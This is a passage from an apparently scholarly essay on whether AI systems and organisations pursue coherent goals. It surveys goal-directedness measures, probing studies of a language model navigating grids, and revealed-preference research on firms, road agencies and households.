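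In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and its goal is to make patients healthy. Blood pressure also affects the disease. Hospital staff then want to use the system for patients who take another drug, which fixes everybody's blood pressure at one particular level. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the disease that the system might have learned. The models agree about all the original patients but give different chances of recovery for the new ones:

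| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the other drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the other drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who had seen only the original patients couldn't tell whether the system would switch to treatment A.

The observer can still put limits on what the system believes. Of the original patients, 40% already have the blood pressure that the drug produces. All of them recover on treatment B, and half recover on A. The records don't show how the other 60% would do at that blood pressure, so for patients on the drug, the system might put the chance of recovery anywhere from 40% to 100% on B, and from 20% to 80% on A. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

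If 90% of the original patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, the range would be 90% to 100% for B and 45% to 55% for A. The observer could then be sure that the system would choose B. In general, past behaviour is a better guide to choices under new conditions when those conditions resemble ones that were common before. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something about blood pressure will change can't rule out any decision, whatever the system has done before.

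The limits widen if the system's model is also somewhat wrong about the original patients. With an accurate model, the system's estimate of treatment B's advantage for patients on the drug lies between −40 and +80 percentage points. When Bellot and colleagues let the model's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the range became −55 to +88.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

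Since several goals can fit the same behaviour, some researchers ask how well each candidate predicts it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They begin with a utility function $U$ and predict how an agent with that goal would act at every level of competence. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, the prediction is

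$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]\big)}.$$

When $\beta$ is zero, the agent chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, it chooses the best option more reliably. The score compares the best of these predictions with random guessing among the $n$ available options:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

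If there are several decisions, their terms are added together.

The standard example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does is −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69, as would one that always avoided it, because MacDermott and colleagues let $\beta$ be negative. They suggest putting a minus sign on the second mouse's score to tell the two apart.

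In the example of the firm, this score rules out one goal but can't distinguish between two others. If "safety first" means only that the firm prefers the safer plan, it predicts one choice correctly and the other incorrectly, which is no better than a coin toss. The minimum safety score and the value for each doubling both predict the two choices perfectly, so each scores 1.39, the maximum for two choices between two options.

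When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. An experiment in a simulated grid showed how this can pick out the wrong goal. They computed the best route for an agent rewarded for reaching any square in a set, and varied the size of the set from one to four. As they added squares, the true goal predicted the route less well, because more routes would have satisfied it. But some other goal always predicted the route well. The agent's best route led to the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted it better than the true goal did.

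The observer also has to decide which variables the goal can be about. If it can be about the agent's own actions, every agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score, for much the same reason that any behaviour maximizes some utility function over histories. If the observer leaves out what the agent cares about, the score may be too low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide.

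Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without naming a goal. They ask how much more likely a pattern of behaviour is to come from optimising a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing behaviour at random. In small simulated environments, the behaviour that looked most goal-directed tended to avoid staying put and to keep more states within reach. This method may help to show that a system has some goal, but it doesn't reveal which one.

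### Allowing for what a system can do

A low score may also mean that a system is trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

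In one task Everitt and colleagues used, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. To find out how well the model could measure, they also asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured that well in the main task. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the real ones average 16 cm, the model scores 0.5.

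They tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but did not do so. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance only somewhat. The companies have since replaced these models, so the scores now matter less than the method.

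The method can distinguish low ability from low effort. When asked to plan and build towers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made errors but scored very highly, because they built about as well as they could. GPT-4o built a specified tower nearly perfectly but did no better than the others when it also had to plan, so it scored lower.

But Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They point out that a model's training may also have taught it to keep its answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early and gets a low score may be pursuing the tower only weakly, or it may be pursuing both the tower and brevity with complete consistency.

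### Whether the scores measure anything in the system

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and shouldn't count as discovering a property of that system.

Some of their cases are variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese, every walk is equally good at reaching it, so we can't distinguish a mouse that searches for cheese from one that wanders. If a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in whichever way it turns, we can't tell whether the mouse was trying to get there. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their goal-directedness score is zero when an agent can't affect the thing it might want. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every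 mouse in these cases is as goal-directed as it could be.

This isn't a serious problem if the score measures evidence. If nothing the mouse does affects the cheese, its behaviour gives no evidence about whether it wants cheese, so zero is a sensible score. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that a measure like Everitt and colleagues' could in theory handle such cases by accounting for what the agent can do.

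Their point about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese only if it can eat it now. Whatever goal we settle on, we can add another condition that has made no difference so far. An experimenter can test some of these conditions, for instance by using another kind of cheese, but never all of them. In practice, people only need to distinguish goals that would lead to importantly different behaviour where they plan to use the system. A buyer of the firm's products needs to know whether the firm would ever sell something with a safety score of 1, but may not care how it would choose between scores of 40 and 50.

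The measures are hardest to apply when there are two mice. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the other mouse expects it to do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that calculating what each should do soon becomes impractical, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for composite systems because their parts constantly respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest running realistic simulations of many agents and watching how goal-directed behaviour develops, although they admit that people may later use the agents in ways the simulations didn't include.

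Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the scores depend on the observer's choices. But two observers who agree on the candidate goals, the variables and the setting will get the same score, and they can check the score's predictions against new behaviour. That is enough for many purposes, and Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to such measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

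Arghal and colleagues take up these criticisms and conclude that researchers should look inside a model as well as at its behaviour. In their behavioural tests, the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal.

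They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model took the key 67% of the time.

The model seems to have a slight preference for keys. But it may aim only to reach the goal and mistakenly expect keys to be useful, perhaps because they usually are in puzzles. The extra experiments show that "take the best route to the goal" is an incomplete description of its behaviour, but not whether the missing part is a second goal or a false belief.

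### Breaking a tie with a stated goal

If two goals fit a system's behaviour equally well, statements by the system or its owners may help to choose between them. Suppose that before either choice, the firm had published a policy of rejecting any plan with a safety score below 2. That policy seems to favour the goal of meeting a minimum score over the goal that puts a fixed value on each doubling of safety.

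How strongly the published policy favours a real minimum depends on how likely the firm would have been to publish it with and without one. Suppose the two goals were equally plausible to begin with, and that 80% of firms with a real minimum publish such a policy, compared with 20% of firms without one. The policy then makes a real minimum four times as likely as the alternative. If a regulator requires every firm to publish the same sentence, the policy is not evidence for either goal.

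Bellot and colleagues' medical example shows the same dependence. Suppose the system pursues its own notion of health, which may differ from the measured one. If at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the measurement are also healthy by the system's notion, the observer can place the advantage the system sees in treatment B between −64 and +82 percentage points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two notions are related, the system's past behaviour doesn't narrow the range at all.

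A system's stated goal can help decide between goals that fit its behaviour equally well, if there is independent evidence that the statement is connected to what the system does. For example, the system may read the statement before it acts, or its earlier statements may have correctly predicted choices that could have gone the other way. But even people's sincere accounts of themselves can be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with people about which choice between gambles was rational, and some of those people changed their minds.

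Using a stated goal to decide which choices are mistakes is circular when we are trying to establish whether the goal matches the behaviour. Suppose the firm's mission statement puts safety first. An observer might classify the choice of (10, 2) as a mistake because it conflicts with the mission, and then report that the firm's behaviour fits its mission apart from one mistake. The observer could dismiss any other conflicting choice in the same way, so no choice could be evidence that the firm doesn't pursue its mission.

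The observer can avoid this by deciding in advance what counts as a mistake, such as a choice made in a hurry or with the wrong figures, and by testing the goal on choices not used to select it. If the firm later takes (20, 1) over (5, 2), with time to think and accurate figures, it has no minimum safety score of 2, whatever policy it has published.

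## The case for preferences behind words and deeds

Suppose the firm takes (20, 1) over (5, 2) because a faulty test gave the first plan a safety score of 3. The choice breaks the firm's published policy, but the firm may still want every plan to score at least 2 for safety. If coherence arguments are about inner preferences, neither the policy nor the choice settles whether the firm is coherent. We have to ask whether the wants and beliefs behind them are consistent.

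### Choices depend on beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has long made this point against economists who treat preferences as only patterns of choice. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, called the notion of revealed preference unclear and said that economists should abandon it. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, uses an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice with opposite preferences, and you can't tell which preference is whose without knowing what each believes.

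The same problem affects money pumps. Suppose the managers replace the purchasing department's three agents with one buyer that cares only about safety. The broker lies to the buyer three times, saying first that Ardle's parts have failed an inspection, then that Corvo's have, and finally that Brisk's have and the report about Ardle was a mix-up. The buyer pays for three swaps and ends up with its original contract and $1,500 less, as the department did. But its preferences were consistent throughout, and every swap made sense given what the broker had told it. An observer who has only the order book can't tell whether the purchaser needs better information, as the buyer does, or a different way of making decisions, as the department does.

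Hausman also argues that people have preferences about things they can't choose. No single voter chooses who wins an election, but how people vote depends on who they want to win. Someone's last vote helps to predict their next one, between two different candidates, only because it is evidence of which policies and personalities they favour.

For Hausman, a preference is a ranking of alternatives by everything the person considers relevant. He doesn't think anyone's actual rankings satisfy the axioms, and he says a complete and transitive ranking of the complicated alternatives people face would be a remarkable intellectual achievement. So if coherence arguments are about inner preferences, we shouldn't assume those preferences are more coherent than the behaviour they produce.

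### Putting the beliefs into the options

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts that economists need to know something about an agent's beliefs, but only to describe the agent's options correctly. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) repeats Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. An economist who records that Sam prefers wasabi will predict badly what Sam will eat next. If the economist describes the option as Sam saw it, as avocado, the record is correct, and a preference can still be just a pattern in what Sam chooses or would choose.

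Hausman finds this awkward because it means that Tony and Vincent didn't make the same choice. Vincent chose Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio, and Tony chose it when he thought he couldn't. Nobody watching them eat could see the difference. Thoma accepts such drawbacks mainly because economists can then ignore how people's minds work. Beck replies that functionalism has the same advantage. A functionalist identifies a preference by its causal role, which is to combine with beliefs to produce choices, regardless of what it is made of.

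Another of Thoma's arguments is harder to answer. In her example, she drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next to keep her nerves down before an important meeting. We need options as specific as "tea before an important meeting" to fit both choices into one consistent ranking. Her attitudes seem simpler, perhaps a liking for coffee and a wish to stay calm. Thoma says in her *Reply to Hausman* (2023) that the best explanations of people's choices often refer to such attitudes, which concern particular aspects of the options rather than whole options. Hausman answers that the detailed ranking is an idealization on either account, since Thoma's observable choices are only coffee one day and tea the next.

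Hausman and Thoma agree that an observer needs to know about an agent's beliefs as well as its choices. This doesn't imply that the agent contains a ranking we could check against the axioms. It may contain only something like a taste for coffee and a dislike of feeling nervous, and the ranking may be our summary of what these lead to.

### How pressure towards coherence reaches an agent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, uses inner preferences to answer Shah's objection that any behaviour maximizes something. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting in the car. In the other, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off. The difference in what the couples want is real, even while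 both cars are parked, and it helps to predict what will happen.

Her example of an AI system is Assistant-Bot, which buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a dollar off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than it had at $5. If its choices come from wanting a better membership and wanting to save money, and it weighs these differently each time, then it has a reason to change. It has that reason even if an observer can excuse the same choices by saying that Assistant-Bot likes agreeing to things.

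Grace describes three ways this pressure can act. The agent may reform its own preferences, its makers or a selection process may favour more coherent versions, or coherent competitors may do better. She concentrates on self-reform and expects the other two to work similarly. They may differ more than she expects, because a customer or a competitor can respond to wasted money without knowing what the agent wants. Only self-reform has to work by way of the agent's own preferences, and it requires an agent that can notice a conflict, care about it and act on it.

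She also argues that becoming consistent will usually make an agent more goal-directed. Suppose an agent will swap a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones. If it becomes consistent, it will more likely settle on a rate of about twelve than start valuing the exact series of swaps it has already made. It will then waste less and get more of what it was after. Similarly, a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities will put a lot of effort into undoing its own work, even if none of them tries to thwart the others.

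These are claims about what is likely, and Grace doesn't say how strong the pressure is. She points out that after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, people still give inconsistent answers to questions like the one about $1 million and $5 million.

### Why an incoherent agent would want to change

Grace notes that it isn't obvious why a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform. Suppose an agent considers an apple worth exactly $1 in some trades and exactly $2 in others. It would swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, and consider both swaps fair. It would also make both swaps in reverse. If we take all its valuations equally seriously, the agent is indifferent between having $1 and having $2, so it hasn't lost anything by its own standards.

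The agent has a reason to reform its preferences only if we give some of them more authority than others. Assistant-Bot has to trust its view that $5 is better than $6 for the same membership more than it trusts the comparisons that led it to pay $6. People usually do this. Someone who notices that they have paid to end up where they started will normally regret the payment rather than conclude that money is worthless. But an AI system might not share that habit, and the habit doesn't follow from the axioms.

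The purchasing department has such a reason, because its agents disagree about suppliers but not about money. All three would rather have the Ardle contract and the $1,500 than the contract alone.

### What counts as a preference inside an agent

Richard Ngo replied to Grace that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer of expected utility. Grace suggests in a footnote that something inside an agent counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's objection still applies. He said he didn't know what Grace's claim that agents with weak goals have reason to become maximizers meant, but he didn't say it was wrong.

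Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies on reaching zero. You could prove theorems about health points, and they obviously relate to health, but a doctor trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Another commenter replied that proving doctors should use health points to decide which patients to treat first would be a great advance, even without a definition of damage. Ngo agreed about choosing between patients, which he compared to how economists use utility, but he worried about people using utility to understand how a mind works or to design one.

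Shah repeated that the arguments presuppose an agent that cares about things, and he doubted whether GPT-3 did. He accepted that they apply to an agent that cares about reasonably simple things. He and Grace largely agreed in the end that there may be a force that turns weak goals into stronger ones, that it probably doesn't act on systems with no goals, and that nobody knows how strongly it acts on systems between having no goals and having strong ones.

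Ngo is right that we lack a general definition, but the example of the two cars shows that we can sometimes do without one. You could find out which couple was arguing by listening to them. Whether anyone can do something similar with an AI system depends partly on what preferences are, and philosophers disagree about that.

Realists think preferences are real states that produce behaviour. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare them to electrons, which scientists can't observe directly but have good reason to believe in. A realist about AI would expect researchers to find something in a model that represents outcomes, ranks them and affects what the model does.

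Interpretationists think that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its words and actions. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed versions of this view, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied it to language models in 2025. An interpretationist would treat both the firm's safety policy and its choice of (20, 1) as evidence of what the firm wants. The firm may want a minimum score and have misread the test, or the policy may have been for show. If the first interpretation makes better sense of everything the firm says and does, then on this view the firm wants a minimum score, and there is no further fact about what it wants.

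The choice between these views affects what a coherence argument can predict. On Davidson's view, we can interpret someone only by assuming that they are mostly rational. A system that was incoherent enough would then have no preferences, so the claim that agents with preferences are fairly coherent would be true partly by definition. For a realist, the same claim is an empirical one about what is inside those agents, and it could turn out to be false.

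### Decoding a model's map and its plans

Arghal and colleagues examined the internal computations of GPT-OSS-20B, the model that picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs. They recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and trained separate programs called probes to extract information from them. One probe, trained to reconstruct the grid, identified around 70% of the squares correctly, and its best estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average.

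They then checked the model's moves against the reconstructed map and found that, on average, 82.5% were the best available. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and the real grid accounted for slightly more of the model's moves overall, about 87%.

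Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. With activations recorded after the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for guessing. It predicted long sequences better from activations recorded before reasoning, getting the first five moves right 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

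This is evidence that the model represents its surroundings and, to some extent, its plans, but it doesn't explain the model's behaviour with the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt may compete with associations from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. Their map probe looked only for the agent, the goal, walls and open squares, so it couldn't show whether the model had a preference for the key or predicted that it would need it.

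### The gap between belief and action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether a model acts on what it believes. They studied 3,194 decisions from 200 runs through one grid, in which the model had to fetch a key and open a door. They used probes to estimate where the model thought it was, whether it thought it had the key, and whether it thought the door was open. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to assign each situation a value based on the model's moves.

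The belief-action gap is the expected value that the model gives up by not making the best move in light of its beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

Here $\hat q$ is the decoded belief about the current situation $s$, $a$ is the model's move, $T(s,a)$ is the situation that results from that move, and $g$ is the inferred value.

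Suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the model thinks it is in one square and a 30% chance that it thinks it is in another. Moving up is worth 2 from the first square and nothing from the second, while moving left is worth 1 from either. Moving up is therefore worth 1.4 on average, so if the model moves left, it gets 0.4 less than it could have expected. Being unsure causes a separate loss. If the model knew where it was, it could move up from the first square and left from the second, which would be worth 1.7 on average, or 0.3 more than always moving up.

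Okcu and colleagues compared the model's decisions after it had reasoned with those it made when they forced it to answer immediately:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Exact square decoded correctly, in situations new to the probe | 34.8% | 13.1% |

The gap fell by more than 40%, although the decoded beliefs became less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making its beliefs about its situation more precise.

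However, blurred beliefs can also shrink the gap by themselves. If the probes in the example gave each square a 50% chance, moving up and moving left would both be worth 1, and the gap for moving left would drop from 0.4 to zero even though the model made the same move. The total in the table accounts for this, and it fell by only 0.1. In situations that weren't in the probes' training data, it fell from 0.700 to 0.670.

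Another problem is that the method infers the model's values from the same moves it then uses those values to judge. A blocked move leaves the model in place, so if it kept walking into a wall from one square, the method could conclude that it liked that square. The apparent gap would then shrink even if the model was simply confused. The gap tends to be smaller when the inferred values fit the moves better, and they did fit better after reasoning. In a held-out test, they predicted 45.2% of moves after reasoning and 29.2% before, compared with 25% for guessing. The result therefore shows that the model's moves are easier to reconcile with a single set of values after reasoning. To show that the model was acting on its own values, researchers would need separate evidence of those values, such as the choices between outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues collected from language models.

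### Information that doesn't control anything

A probe may find information in activations that the model doesn't use when it chooses an action, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed without affecting it. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it in the activations and see whether the action changes.

Okcu and colleagues tried this at a place in the model where a probe could detect how decided the model was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern of the same size. Replacing everything the model had stored there for its last 12 tokens (the short pieces of text it processes) with the equivalent from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. When Arghal and colleagues edited activations to shift the agent or the goal, the model's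 choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

These failures don't prove that the model doesn't use the information. It may store the same information in several places, so that editing one has little effect, or the edits may have been too crude. Okcu and colleagues make a similar point about the limits of their own tests.

Changing the model's written reasoning had much larger effects. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. When they forced an answer, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move from the second decision and 13% to 17% to the move from the first. This supports the case for declared objectives a little because it shows that text can steer what a model does, but reasoning about a grid isn't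 a statement of goals.

The same experiments show why an observer can't rely on the text alone. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, and almost always before the model wrote down a decision. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked the way it had chosen to go.

Together, the two studies give some support to realism about beliefs and plans, but much less to realism about preferences, because neither study found a ranking of outcomes inside the model. Okcu and colleagues inferred a ranking from behaviour, as Ngo said Grace's account would end up doing.

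### Looking inside a department

The purchasing department has no single internal system for researchers to examine. If they could decode each agent's preferences perfectly, they would find three consistent rankings, none of which would be the department's.

A functionalist can say that the three rankings and the voting rule together play the role of the department's preferences, because they produce its orders. Those preferences are circular, so the department is incoherent. Hausman leaves room for something like this. He accepts Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of dispositions that depend on beliefs. His own account, which treats preferences as mental states, covers only people.

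An interpretationist might decide that the department's charter and orders make so little sense together that the department has no preferences and only its agents do. A coherence argument would then apply to each agent separately, and all three would pass despite the $30,000 loss. This is a weakness of looking for preferences behind behaviour in a composite system, because an analyst can declare every part coherent while the whole keeps losing money.

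The same thing can happen with one person and one AI system. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and then your AI system buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. Each of you may be consistent, but together you could have done better. She thinks this gives you a reason to change the system, much as an agent has a reason to resolve its own conflicts.

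The purchasing department's agents all have a reason to reform, but they would disagree about how. To break the circle, they have to overrule one of the three votes. Overruling the vote for Corvo over Ardle gives the price agent's ranking, overruling the vote for Ardle over Brisk gives the delivery agent's, and overruling the vote for Brisk over Corvo gives the defects agent's. Each agent would prefer the fix that gives its own ranking, so they may stay stuck for a long time, like the couple who can't choose between the mountain and the sea.

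The managers could end the argument by making the department follow its charter. The department's orders would then be consistent, but anyone who decoded the agents' preferences would still find three rankings that conflict with one another and with the orders.

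## Stated goals and actual conduct in firms, households and agencies

In *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), the sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the distinction between official goals, which an organization's leaders announce, and operative goals, which its policies actually serve. He applied it to hospitals, whose official goal may be to care for the sick. That goal doesn't settle how much to spend on research or how many patients to treat for free. Perrow argued that those decisions tend to follow the interests of whichever group handles the hospital's most critical task. Trustees dominate when money is the main problem, doctors when medical skill is, and administrators when the work becomes hard to coordinate.

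A hospital can keep the same charter for fifty years while the goals it pursues in practice change several times as different groups take charge. An observer who pooled the decisions from all those years would probably find contradictions, even if each group had been consistent while it was in charge.

In *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964), Herbert Simon doubted that organizations usually pursue a goal. He wrote that it is clearer to think of people in organizations as looking for a course of action that satisfies a set of constraints. They may single out one constraint and call it the goal, but the choice is partly arbitrary. For example, someone planning a diet can look for the cheapest one that is nutritious enough, or for the most nutritious one within a budget.

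A set of constraints can pass a coherence test without preventing needless spending. Suppose a firm's purchasing department wants only a supplier that delivers within a week, passes inspection and costs no more than $10,000 in total. Its utility function assigns 1 to any contract that meets these conditions and 0 to any other. If three suppliers meet them at $9,000 each, a broker who charges $500 a swap could sell the department two swaps before it refused a third for exceeding the limit. The firm's owners might count the $1,000 as a loss, but the department would not, because it only wanted to keep the total within $10,000.

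In *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985), Henry Mintzberg and James Waters defined strategy by behaviour, as a pattern in a stream of actions. Under this definition, a company can have a strategy that nobody in it intended.

### Inferring priorities from roads

To find such a pattern, an observer needs a record of what an organization chose and what it rejected. Road agencies keep unusually good records because they usually compare several routes or projects before building. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1975) developed a method for inferring from such decisions a rule that the organization behaves as if it were following. McFadden (1976), a companion paper with the same main title, applied the method to the freeway routes that the California Division of Highways selected.

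The method belongs to a family of models that economists call logit models. The analyst describes each possible route $j$ by a list of features $z_j$, such as its cost and the travel time it saves, and supposes that the agency picks it with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(\beta\cdot z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\beta\cdot z_k)}.$$

The formula has the same mathematical form as the one used for MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score, but here the analyst looks for the weights $\beta$ that make the agency's actual choices most probable.

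Suppose saving $1 million is estimated to add 0.5 to a route's total, and each home demolished to subtract 0.025. If two routes differed only in that one cost $2 million more, the agency would pick the cheaper one 73% of the time. It would also be acting as if sparing a home were worth $50,000, since 0.025 is a twentieth of 0.5. Its engineers, like the hospital administrator Robert, may never have thought of that price.

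McFadden used the method to examine which form of benefit-cost calculation fitted the Division's choices, how the Division implicitly valued indirect benefits and costs, and whether politics influenced its routes. An official benefit-cost rule and a political motive can both influence the same choices, and a model that includes both can estimate how much each matters.

Unlike Afriat's test, which can show that no increasing utility function fits a record of choices, a logit model always produces some weights. If an agency often contradicts itself, the model treats the contradictions as chance, and the weights shrink towards zero.

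That makes a poor fit hard to interpret, as a Norwegian case shows. In *The barely revealed preference behind road investment priorities*, Fridstrom and Elvik (1997) studied how regional officials ranked competing road projects within each county. Their model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which officials pick the best project, then the best of those left, and so on. Costs and benefits had statistically significant but marginal effects on the rankings. Costs counted for more than benefits, and officials preferred smaller projects to larger ones with the same ratio of benefits to costs. Even with other project attributes included, the models explained only a fairly small share of the rankings.

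The officials may have ranked projects inconsistently, followed clear criteria that the data left out, or differed from one another in the criteria they used. Any of these would lower the fit. The preference for small projects isn't incoherent. If project A costs 10 and brings benefits of 20, and project B costs 100 and brings 200, someone who wants the largest net benefit from a single project should choose B, but someone who wants to leave money for other projects could reasonably choose A. The study does count against the idea that a benefit-cost rule determined the officials' priorities.

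### One policy, two kinds of official

In Sweden the rule does affect decisions, though it affects civil servants' decisions more than politicians'. The national road administration began using benefit-cost analysis as a planning tool in the 1970s, and Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2018) say it gradually became a pillar of national policy for roads and railways. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2015), in *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?*, compared the choices of Swedish civil servants and politicians. A project's benefit-cost ratio strongly affected whether the civil servants selected it, especially if it was expensive. It affected the politicians' selections only weakly, and only for small projects. In Norway, neither benefits nor costs seemed to affect which projects went ahead. Governments in both countries tended to favour regions where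 they had strong electoral support.

An observer who treated the Swedish state as one decision-maker would find that it follows its declared policy to a moderate degree. That average describes neither the politicians nor the civil servants, and it would be a bad basis for predicting what happens if the politicians delegate more decisions or take some back.

In other cases the official goals are too incomplete for conduct to contradict them. In 1998 the British government published a review of 68 road schemes that assessed each one against five objectives: environment, safety, economy, accessibility and integration. Without weights, these objectives give only an incomplete ranking. They don't determine, for example, whether a safer road through a beautiful valley is better than a more dangerous one around it. Nellthorp and Mackie (2000), in *The UK Roads Review*, looked for the model that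 best reproduced the government's decisions and used it to infer the weights those decisions implied. The decisions supply the missing weights, so the stated objectives and the decisions are two parts of one goal, and neither can be used to check the other.

In *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) took the same approach to California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in a 2008 referendum. They modelled the railway's economic effects and found that support was higher in places that stood to gain more. By comparing the proposed network with alternative designs, they inferred that the planners gave a lot of weight to political support.

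The planners may well have acted coherently, then, with votes among the things they pursued. But the railway could not be built without winning its referendum, so planners who valued votes for their own sake might have drawn similar maps to planners who needed votes to build anything. Telling them apart would require a decision in which votes no longer affected whether the railway was built.

### Couples who don't share a utility function

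Few households write down their goals, so economists who want to know whether a couple acts as one agent have to look at what the couple buys. Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori did this in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998), using surveys of household spending in Canada.

Their test uses how purchases respond to prices. Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in a household's purchases of good $i$ when the price of good $j$ rises slightly and the household gets just enough extra money to afford what it bought before. If the household maximizes one utility function, then $S_{ij} = S_{ji}$ for every pair of goods. For example, if a small compensated rise in the price of tea makes the household buy more coffee, an equal compensated rise in the price of coffee must increase its purchases of tea by the same amount.

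People living alone passed the test, in the sense that the data didn't reject the hypothesis, but couples failed. Two couples with the same total income also tended to spend it differently if the partners' shares of that income differed, which shouldn't happen if both couples maximize the same utility function.

Browning and Chiappori then tested a weaker hypothesis, which is that couples are efficient. A couple is efficient if no other way of spending its money would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. Such a couple acts as if it maximized

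$$\mu\,u_A + (1-\mu)\,u_B,$$

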